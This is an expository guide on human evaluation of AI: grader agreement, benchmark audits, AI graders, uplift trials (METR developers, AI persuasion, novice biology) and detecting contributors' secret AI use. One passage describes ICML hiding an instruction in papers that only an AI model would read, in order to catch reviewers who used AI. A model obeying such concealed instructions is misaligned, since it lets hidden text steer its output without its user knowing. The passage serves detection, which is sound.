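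When two graders disagree, a senior grader can decide, or the two can talk until they agree. This is called adjudication. Either way, the lead should keep the original grades. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of whether AI systems that control robots understand physical risks, two experts scored responses separately and then resolved their differences. The study uses the resolved labels as its standard but calculates agreement from the original scores. Agreement calculated after the discussion would have been perfect because the experts had already resolved their differences.

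Random grading errors also make models look more alike. Suppose one model deserves to pass on 90% of answers and another on 60%, and graders wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. The measured pass rates will be 82% and 58%, so a 30-point difference shrinks to 24. Grading more answers will narrow the margin of error but won't move the measured difference back towards 30.

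### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of answers on which two graders agree can look good even when both are nearly guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each passed answers at random at their own overall pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

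Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so *p_e* is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full counts show why 84% was flattering:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 72 | 8 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 12 |

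Grader B failed only 12 of the 20 answers that grader A failed. The graders therefore disagree on 40% of those answers, which are the ones that matter if the study is meant to count unsafe answers. The kappa is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 answers, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.72.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used an AI model as one of its graders. The model agreed with the human author on 72.2% of safety-risk labels, but a grader who called every case safe would have scored 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, and the model found none of the 11 cases the author had labelled risky. With so few cases, a grader that catches one risky case in five would still miss all 11 about 9% of the time. Even so, a grader with these results is unsuitable for finding risks.

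Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders. If the two graders above had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 84%, *p_e* would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. Readers therefore cannot directly compare a kappa from a set that is nearly all passes with one from a balanced set such as *EmbodiSafety*'s, which had 144 passes and 156 failures in one of its two parts. A report should give the counts so that readers can work out both.

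Graders can also have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two people who learned the same mistaken instruction can agree perfectly. Only gold items or an outside expert will expose the mistake.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Some disagreements between graders come from misreading or fatigue and disappear when a grader looks again. Others remain because competent people want different things or expect different outcomes. The lead has to distinguish the two, because more training reduces mistakes but can only hide differences in what graders want or expect.

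Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had to deal with both in *TASTE*. They wanted to test whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety, where the only available standard was researchers' opinions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 model-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. In the transcripts, some pairs disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others found that one of them had misread the proposal.

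Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, a measure on which chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

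Baig and colleagues credit discussion and filtering for strong confidence with raising agreement from 53% to 68%. Without the filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident researchers it rose by nine points, but the margin of error on that rise is at least ±16 points, because there were 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Discussion may have taught people which of their opinions deserved confidence, or the rise may be due to chance. A lead who copies the method should keep the confidence question, which adds almost no work, and test whether the discussion is worth an extra hour of everyone's time.

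Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and capped how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%, or a kappa of about 0.54 if chance agreement is one half. On the 50 pairs they could check against another researcher who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Such filtering is reasonable for building a test, because a label that experts do not share cannot fairly count as the right answer. But the 77% applies only to the clearest cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals, these researchers agreed about half the time, which is the level expected by chance.

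People can also disagree because they have seen different information. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot unsound research ideas, took its original labels from reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR, whose reviewers read finished papers. Experts then relabelled some of the same ideas after reading only the proposal. A plan can look sound and fail in practice, so the two groups can disagree without either being wrong. *SoundnessBench* scores models against each set of labels, and separately on the cases where the two sets agree.

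If two graders still disagree after rereading the same evidence, the lead should usually record both grades. When the study needs a single label, a majority vote is acceptable as long as the report gives the split, because readers learn more from "three of five physicians would have sent this patient to hospital" than from "correct answer: hospital".

### What audits of published benchmarks found

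Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 questions from specialists around the world, shows the risk of accepting questions without an independent solution. Its organisers offered prizes for questions and accepted only those that leading models failed. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than about five minutes.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It had an AI agent search the literature for evidence on each answer, and human experts checked a sample of the agent's verdicts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers conflict with published research. For one question, the answer key listed oganesson as the rarest noble gas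 on Earth in 2002. Oganesson is an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, and it may not be a gas. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions by the benchmark's organisers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Both figures are high for an answer key, though they use different standards and cover somewhat different questions.

The rule that models must fail each question probably raised the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong key. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones survive, so 21% of the accepted questions are faulty. If models answer 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 34%. It keeps rising as models improve, unless an expert independently solves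 each surviving question.

Faulty tests can do similar damage in software evaluations. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and automated tests check whether a model's code solves each one. Developers had screened the problems in 2024 to remove tests that would reject valid solutions. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, with an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of the original fix that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't part of the problem.

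The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because it expected trouble there. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher if some of the other 362 are also faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed the rest would score at most 84%. A model can score higher by remembering the original fixes from its training data, which OpenAI also found to be a problem, so the benchmark rewards memory on the faulty problems.

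OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. So a lead who turns existing work into test questions still needs someone to solve each question from its written description alone.

#### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Automatic tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if fellow reviewers rated their work highly.

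METR also mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. These work like gold items, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some had probably become outdated, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. They also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement concerned finishing touches. To account for the human acceptance rate, METR divided each AI system's rate by 0.68, so a system with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

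After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Across all problems, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the code broke something else or did not fix the original problem. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, concludes that working code can still be a burden to maintain.

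The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% is based on only 47 human changes. This gives it a margin of about ±13 points, which METR's published intervals do not include. If the true rate were 55%, the system that scored 50% would score 62%, and if it were 81%, the system would score 42%. The AI systems had a single attempt, whereas people normally revise their code after a first review, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

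OpenAI's and METR's findings can both be true, because the same benchmark can reject some good solutions and accept many that no maintainer would want. METR had maintainers review a few changes that failed the automatic tests, and they would have accepted a change on only one of 27 problems (3.7%), far below the rate of faulty tests in OpenAI's audit. But with only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. A faulty test also does no harm when the code it rejects is bad anyway.

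Employers can also find a model's work inadequate even when it scores well on tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Replacing the graders with models

Expert grades are expensive, and every new model needs a fresh set. If a physician took 30 seconds to check each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, grading one model would take about 400 hours. An AI grader can do it overnight, apply the same instructions to every answer, and regrade everything when the lead finds a mistake in the rubric.

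Models grade well when the rubric is well specified. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its grader. When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria with those of physicians, the model agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. The comparison covered 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, and these are probably clearer than the thousands written for single conversations. In *EmbodiSafety*, where experts had a reference answer and definite points to check, GPT-5 agreed with them more closely than any other model did. In one part of the test, it passed three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%).

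*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, compared two AI graders with 320 human labels. Each grader matched the human labels about 82% of the time (kappa 0.67). Both did worst at labelling what happened to the model's original claim (kappas 0.52 and 0.40), and the two human annotators also agreed least on that question. This suggests that the category is poorly defined, and a clearer definition might help both people and models.

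Agreement between two AI graders is much weaker evidence. In *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether assistants notice urgent dangers, two models agreed on 96.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.93. A person who audited a different set of labels in the study agreed with them less, with a kappa of 0.53. The two kappas are not directly comparable, because the label sets differ and a single auditor can be wrong. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and so agree on wrong labels.

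One way to reduce human grading is to have two models grade everything and send only their disagreements to people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of AI research papers, did this with models from different families. When the models disagreed about whether a paper was relevant, human reviewers sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. People also need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, because otherwise nobody would see the cases where both models make the same mistake.

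#### Tasks that depend on judgement

Graders have less evidence to rely on when they judge whether an idea is good. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work such as legal briefs and engineering plans without knowing who had made it. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with a professional 66% of the time. Using the automatic grader therefore brings a large saving for a small loss in agreement, but this result comes from finished documents, which a grader can inspect for errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects that will probably be harder to grade.

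The models that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE scored between 41% and 60%, compared with 77% for humans. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' errors seem to come partly from dwelling on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to find weaknesses in a safety measure. They did this even though they had the same rubric as the graders, which included an instruction not to. On pairs that answered the same question, this appeared to drive 42% of their decisions, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies a score of only about 23% on the other 18 if that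 figure and its overall score come from the same runs. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

Better prompts might fix these faults, and TASTE may make models look worse than they are. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading 15 proposals and another 60 discussing them, which does come to ten minutes each. The labels record quick opinions, and a model that reasoned more might reach different judgments for good reasons.

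TasteVal avoids this problem by judging research decisions by their results, so a model could do well on it and still be bad at predicting which proposals researchers will like. But TASTE is more relevant to deciding whether to replace human graders. An organisation that wants to know what its experts would say cannot use a grader whose judgements so often differ from theirs, even if the grader sometimes turns out to be right.

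METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though the bar is apparently lower than being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because each new data point needs more expert judgement.

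A lead can decide for each criterion whether a model or an expert should grade it. Models can check whether a reply names the right drug or whether a report cites its sources, once their grades have matched human grades on a trial set of a few hundred answers. Experts should still judge whether a plan is wise. The trial set should contain extra failures, because if 5% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten. The lead should also test the wording of the grading prompt. In *SoundnessBench*, Llama 3.3 caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with a more aggressive one, but with the second prompt it also stopped recognising about a quarter of the sound ones.

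The trial's results do not stay valid forever, because a new model may fail in ways that the old answers did not show. Experts should grade a fresh sample for each new model, and the answers they agree on can become the next gold items.

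## Running experiments on people who work with AI

Uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps the people who use it by comparing people with and without AI. A high benchmark score does not show this, because even a strong model may add little if its users ask it poor questions or spend the time they save on checking its answers.

The effect of AI on a task is the difference between how long the task takes someone with AI and how long it would have taken them without it. Nobody can observe both, because a developer who has fixed a bug once already knows how to fix it. Researchers therefore randomly assign who gets AI, or which tasks people may use it for, and compare the averages. If developers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would partly measure differences between the tasks.

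### What counts as uplift

The size of the effect also depends on which tasks researchers count. In an example from METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change, the same work takes six hours, a gain of 33% (8/6). But the engineer will probably use the spare time for more code changes, completing four documents and eight changes in eight hours. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain is 50% (12/8).

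The gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks, provided that people divide their time sensibly. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. It rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, or by 41%. The three figures differ more when AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. People then do many tasks only because AI has made them quick, and a study that draws up its task list after people have got used to AI will include those tasks.

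### Designing the comparison

Researchers can randomise tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without, and differences in skill between people largely cancel out. This design suits a small group of expensive experts. It works badly when people can use what they learned with AI in the tasks without it, as a novice would after learning a laboratory technique from a chatbot. In that case, researchers randomise people instead. This requires a larger sample, because chance can put most of the skilled people in one group, and it leaves half the participants without AI for the whole study.

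The control condition determines what the result means. A control group with neither AI nor the internet may do much worse than the AI group, but a search engine might have closed most of that gap. For a study of dangerous capabilities, the useful comparison is usually with the resources people already have.

Choosing an outcome to measure is hard because AI can raise some measures without more work getting done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier field studies of programmers counted lines of code, saved changes or submissions, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise all of these counts by writing longer code or leading people to split one change into several. Becker and colleagues instead had developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid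 AI, and then measured how long it took.

Dropout can undo the randomisation. Suppose that 100 people are assigned to work with AI and 100 without it, and that 40 in each group would succeed at the task. If 30 of those failing without AI leave the study, the success rate among those who remain is 57% without AI (40 of 70) and 40% with it (40 of 100), so AI seems to do harm even though it made no difference. Researchers usually guard against this by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who left.

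### METR's trial of 2025

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR between February and June 2025. They looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects through METR's professional networks, Reddit forums and the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 51 developers who filled in an interest form, about 20 qualified and 16 supplied the final data. These 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

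Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a half-hour call, METR trained them to use Cursor. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

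Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Even after the trial, they believed AI had saved them 20%. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and they predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The forecasts did more than reveal the developers' optimism. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the formula

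*ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast time without AI)*

Here *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the change in time is *e^b* − 1. A *b* of about 0.17 gives the published 19%. The adjustment is fair because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flips, so the assignment could not influence the forecasts. A human-data lead can copy this by adding one question per task.

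The recordings helped to explain the result. METR had people label 143 hours of video, or 29% of all the hours worked, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The recordings also showed that errors in self-reported times had not caused the slowdown, which was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report on the same tasks. (Labellers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.)

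Hourly pay rewards slow work, but in this study it did so both on tasks done with AI and on tasks done without it. Becker and colleagues decided against paying a bonus for each finished task, because developers might have split tasks up or lowered their standards to earn more.

The slowdown probably does not apply to most programming. These developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects averaged over a million lines, much of it shaped by decisions that nobody had written down. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings. The 95% interval for the average effect was a 2% to 39% increase in completion time. Treating the 16 developers as a sample, as well as their tasks, gives a somewhat wider interval, which might include no effect. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down and strong evidence that it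 did not save them the 24% of time they expected.

### Why the follow-up could not measure the effect

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported on 24 February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered both estimates unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger.

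The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part. After the first trial, one developer had already said they were unlikely to return because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to get people to accept random assignment.

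An invented example shows what withholding does. Suppose developers have 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 50% of the time on half of them and 10% on the rest, so the true average saving is 30%. If developers withhold 30 of the high-saving tasks, 20 of those and all 50 of the others remain, and the measured average is

*(20 × 50% + 50 × 10%) / 70 = 21%*

| High-saving tasks withheld | Tasks left in the study | Measured saving |
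|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% |
| 10 | 90 | 28% |
| 30 | 70 | 21% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% |

The coin flip cannot correct this, because it comes after the developers have chosen what to submit. A larger study would not correct it either. With 7,000 tasks left out of 10,000, the estimate would still be 21%, and its narrower margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

A lead could put bounds on the bias from withheld tasks by asking developers to log each one, although no such log exists for people who never join. In the example, the 70 submitted tasks contribute 15 points to the true average (70% of 21.4%), and the 30 withheld tasks contribute 30% of the average saving on them. If that saving is between 0% and 90%, the true average is between 15% and 42%. The developers' forecasts for the withheld tasks could help to narrow this wide range.

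Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. METR thought this problem was less severe than developers withholding tasks.

Measuring time had also become difficult because many developers now ran several AI agents at once. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, it still takes an hour by the clock, but the developer spends only 15 minutes of that hour instructing and checking the agent. If the developer reports an hour, the study finds no saving, even though the developer did 45 minutes of other work in that time.

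METR noted that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But AI is probably most useful for the people and tasks missing from the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this kind of trial "now unreliable".

### What METR changed

METR said it would redesign the experiment and listed several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, would make the no-AI condition easier to tolerate. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but they would then work on unfamiliar code, where AI may well help them more than it does on their own code. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to withhold tasks, but the estimate would be less precise and even more people would refuse to take part because they are unwilling to work for weeks without AI.

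Higher pay would not solve the underlying problem, because a control group becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the developer's 20-hour task would cost $3,000 without AI and $300 with it. The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing new attempts by people who have AI with old data, such as METR's timings of unaided people on its time-horizon tasks. That would save most of the cost, but the old and new participants might differ in skill, since they would not have been randomly assigned to the two groups.

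METR has since relied mostly on evidence without a control group. The Chinese version of its research list, *研究*, includes no new randomised trial of developers between February and 20 November 2026. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code to estimate that AI made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher thinks overall productivity rose much less, partly because people give AI the tasks it is good at.

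METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent believed that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Surveys are cheap to run, but these answers are hard to trust. The developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR suggests asking managers about their teams, since they may judge the value of the work more soberly than the people doing it.

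METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company equally. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speed of a company's progress matters more for AI safety than how fast someone fixes a bug, but METR had no control group, so it could identify AI as the cause only by ruling out others, such as faster growth in computing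 power.

### Measuring changes of opinion

Randomised studies remain practical when people can easily go without AI for a few minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities studied whether AI can change political views. They recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific for three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

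The newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the study moved opinions by 11.8 points on average compared with the control group, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. Talking with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that model's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues used such a large sample because they wanted to compare versions of AI persuasion with one another. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 100 people per group to reliably detect a 10-point effect, but nearly 10,000 to detect a 1-point difference. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, while telling models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic prompt.

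Only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants dropped out after being randomly assigned to a condition, but the rate seemed to differ between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and reached the same main conclusions.

People who report a changed opinion on a scale may not vote or donate any differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured political behaviour as well as attitudes, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. That makes the large effects on opinion harder to dismiss. But both kinds of study pay participants, and people may be much less willing to discuss politics with an AI in their own time.

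### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Active Site on whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented a longer virology project. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools, email and messaging for the second group. Everyone had the same four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group.

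The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. This is very weak evidence that AI made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates has an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had based the study's size on success rates of about 19% and 40%, so it was too small when hardly anyone succeeded. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

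Partial progress was more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although results for successive steps of a task are not independent. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. A larger pilot would have shown that the core tasks were too hard to serve as the main outcome.

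Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures unless they had already succeeded at a task. On cell culture, one of the five tasks, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. The groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12), so dropout probably did not create the effect, but the first comparison is safer because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned.

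Participants knew whether they had AI, as they do in almost any uplift study, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do for a novice now.

### Recruitment, supervision and consent

| | Developers, 2025 | Persuasion | Laboratory biology |
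|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 76,977 | 153 |
| What chance assigned | Tasks | People | People |
| Working time | About 31 hours each | About 9 minutes per conversation | Up to 156 hours each |
| Main outcome | Completion time | Opinion on a 100-point scale | Completion of three core tasks |

These studies demand very different work from a human-data lead. METR had to find people who regularly contributed to particular projects, and no participant panel could supply them. To keep them participating, it held check-in calls and gave feedback on their recordings. The roughly 490 hours of work on tasks cost about $74,000, not including staff time and video labelling.

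Prolific could supply the participants for the persuasion study, and software ran the conversations. Much of the human work came afterwards, when professional fact-checkers tested whether AI models could reliably count and judge the 466,769 factual claims the persuading models had made.

The biology trial needed people who were free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, who may learn faster than other novices. Participants spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in a laboratory with staff, equipment and safety rules. A computer-based study needs no laboratory and is much easier to arrange, but it cannot show whether AI helps people with manual skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background, who answered questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience,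 most of whom did one long task.

Before recruiting, researchers normally send their plan to an ethics committee, which American institutions call an institutional review board. The committee considers the risks to participants, the pay, the handling of personal data and the consent form. The form should explain what people will do, what the researchers will record, who will see it and how to leave the study. Researchers also need approval for later changes. Hong and colleagues eased an entry requirement on the second day because so few people were meeting it, and their review board, Advarra, approved this and their other amendments. A lead who expects such changes can get them approved in advance and make them without pausing the study.

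Consent has to cover the risks of each experiment. For developers, the main risk is to privacy, since a screen recording can capture passwords or private messages. METR gave its developers a consent form and a code of conduct, promised not to show the recordings to anyone outside the organisation, and withheld the names of projects whose developers did not agree to have them published.

In a persuasion study, the AI may leave people believing something false. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from committees at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute. They checked the models' claims and rated about 19% of them, nearly 90,000, as inaccurate, and some of the persuasion lasted at least a month. Researchers can't fully warn people beforehand without changing how participants respond, so anyone repeating such a study should correct the important false claims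 before participants leave.

The biology trial carried physical risks, and participants had to complete safety training before starting. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Anyone who withdrew kept the pay for time already worked, because people who would lose their wages by leaving are not free to leave. The results could also endanger people outside the study by showing what AI helps novices to do. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed that risk, and publication required its approval. The trial's two funders each had a representative on the board.

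## Preventing and detecting AI use by contributors

METR's second trial of developer productivity failed largely because developers would not give up AI. One developer told METR that doing too much work the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The same reluctance makes it harder to collect any data that should come from unaided people. Human baselines and control groups often need people to work without AI for hours or days, but fewer professionals want to do this, and some who agree will use AI anyway.

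Expertise doesn't prevent AI use. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had two policies for its reviewers in 2026, and the stricter one banned language models entirely. According to *AI's latest casualty*, the organisers hid an instruction in the papers they sent out, which an AI model would read but a person would not see. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke rules they had explicitly agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them. About a tenth of these reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The method probably missed others, because it works only if a reviewer gives the file to a model and uses its output. These reviewers broke the rules even though they risked having their own papers rejected, and an anonymous contributor usually risks only a fee.

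### Three problems with different effects

Contributors who secretly use AI make unaided human performance look better than it is. Suppose four engineers attempt a task that takes each of them eight hours unaided, but one secretly uses AI and finishes in two. The geometric mean of their times falls from 8 hours to 5.7. Evaluators then credit a model that completes the task with only 5.7 hours of human work and underestimate its time horizon.

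Automated accounts posing as people can distort a human baseline in either direction. A program that picks answers at random lowers the score, while a capable AI agent raises it, so that the baseline partly measures AI performance.

Professionals who normally use AI may have become slower without it. Even if they follow the rules and work without AI, their completion times would make tasks look longer and models more capable than they are. Better detection of AI use would not fix this.

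The effects of secret AI use and lost practice could even cancel out. The result would look plausible but would not accurately describe unaided professionals, either today or a few years ago.

### How many contributors secretly use AI

The first well-known measurement came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a program to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT's release from ones ChatGPT wrote, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It classified between 33% and 46% as AI-written, depending on how much confidence they required. They also recorded keystrokes as a check, and the program classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed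 without pasting anything.

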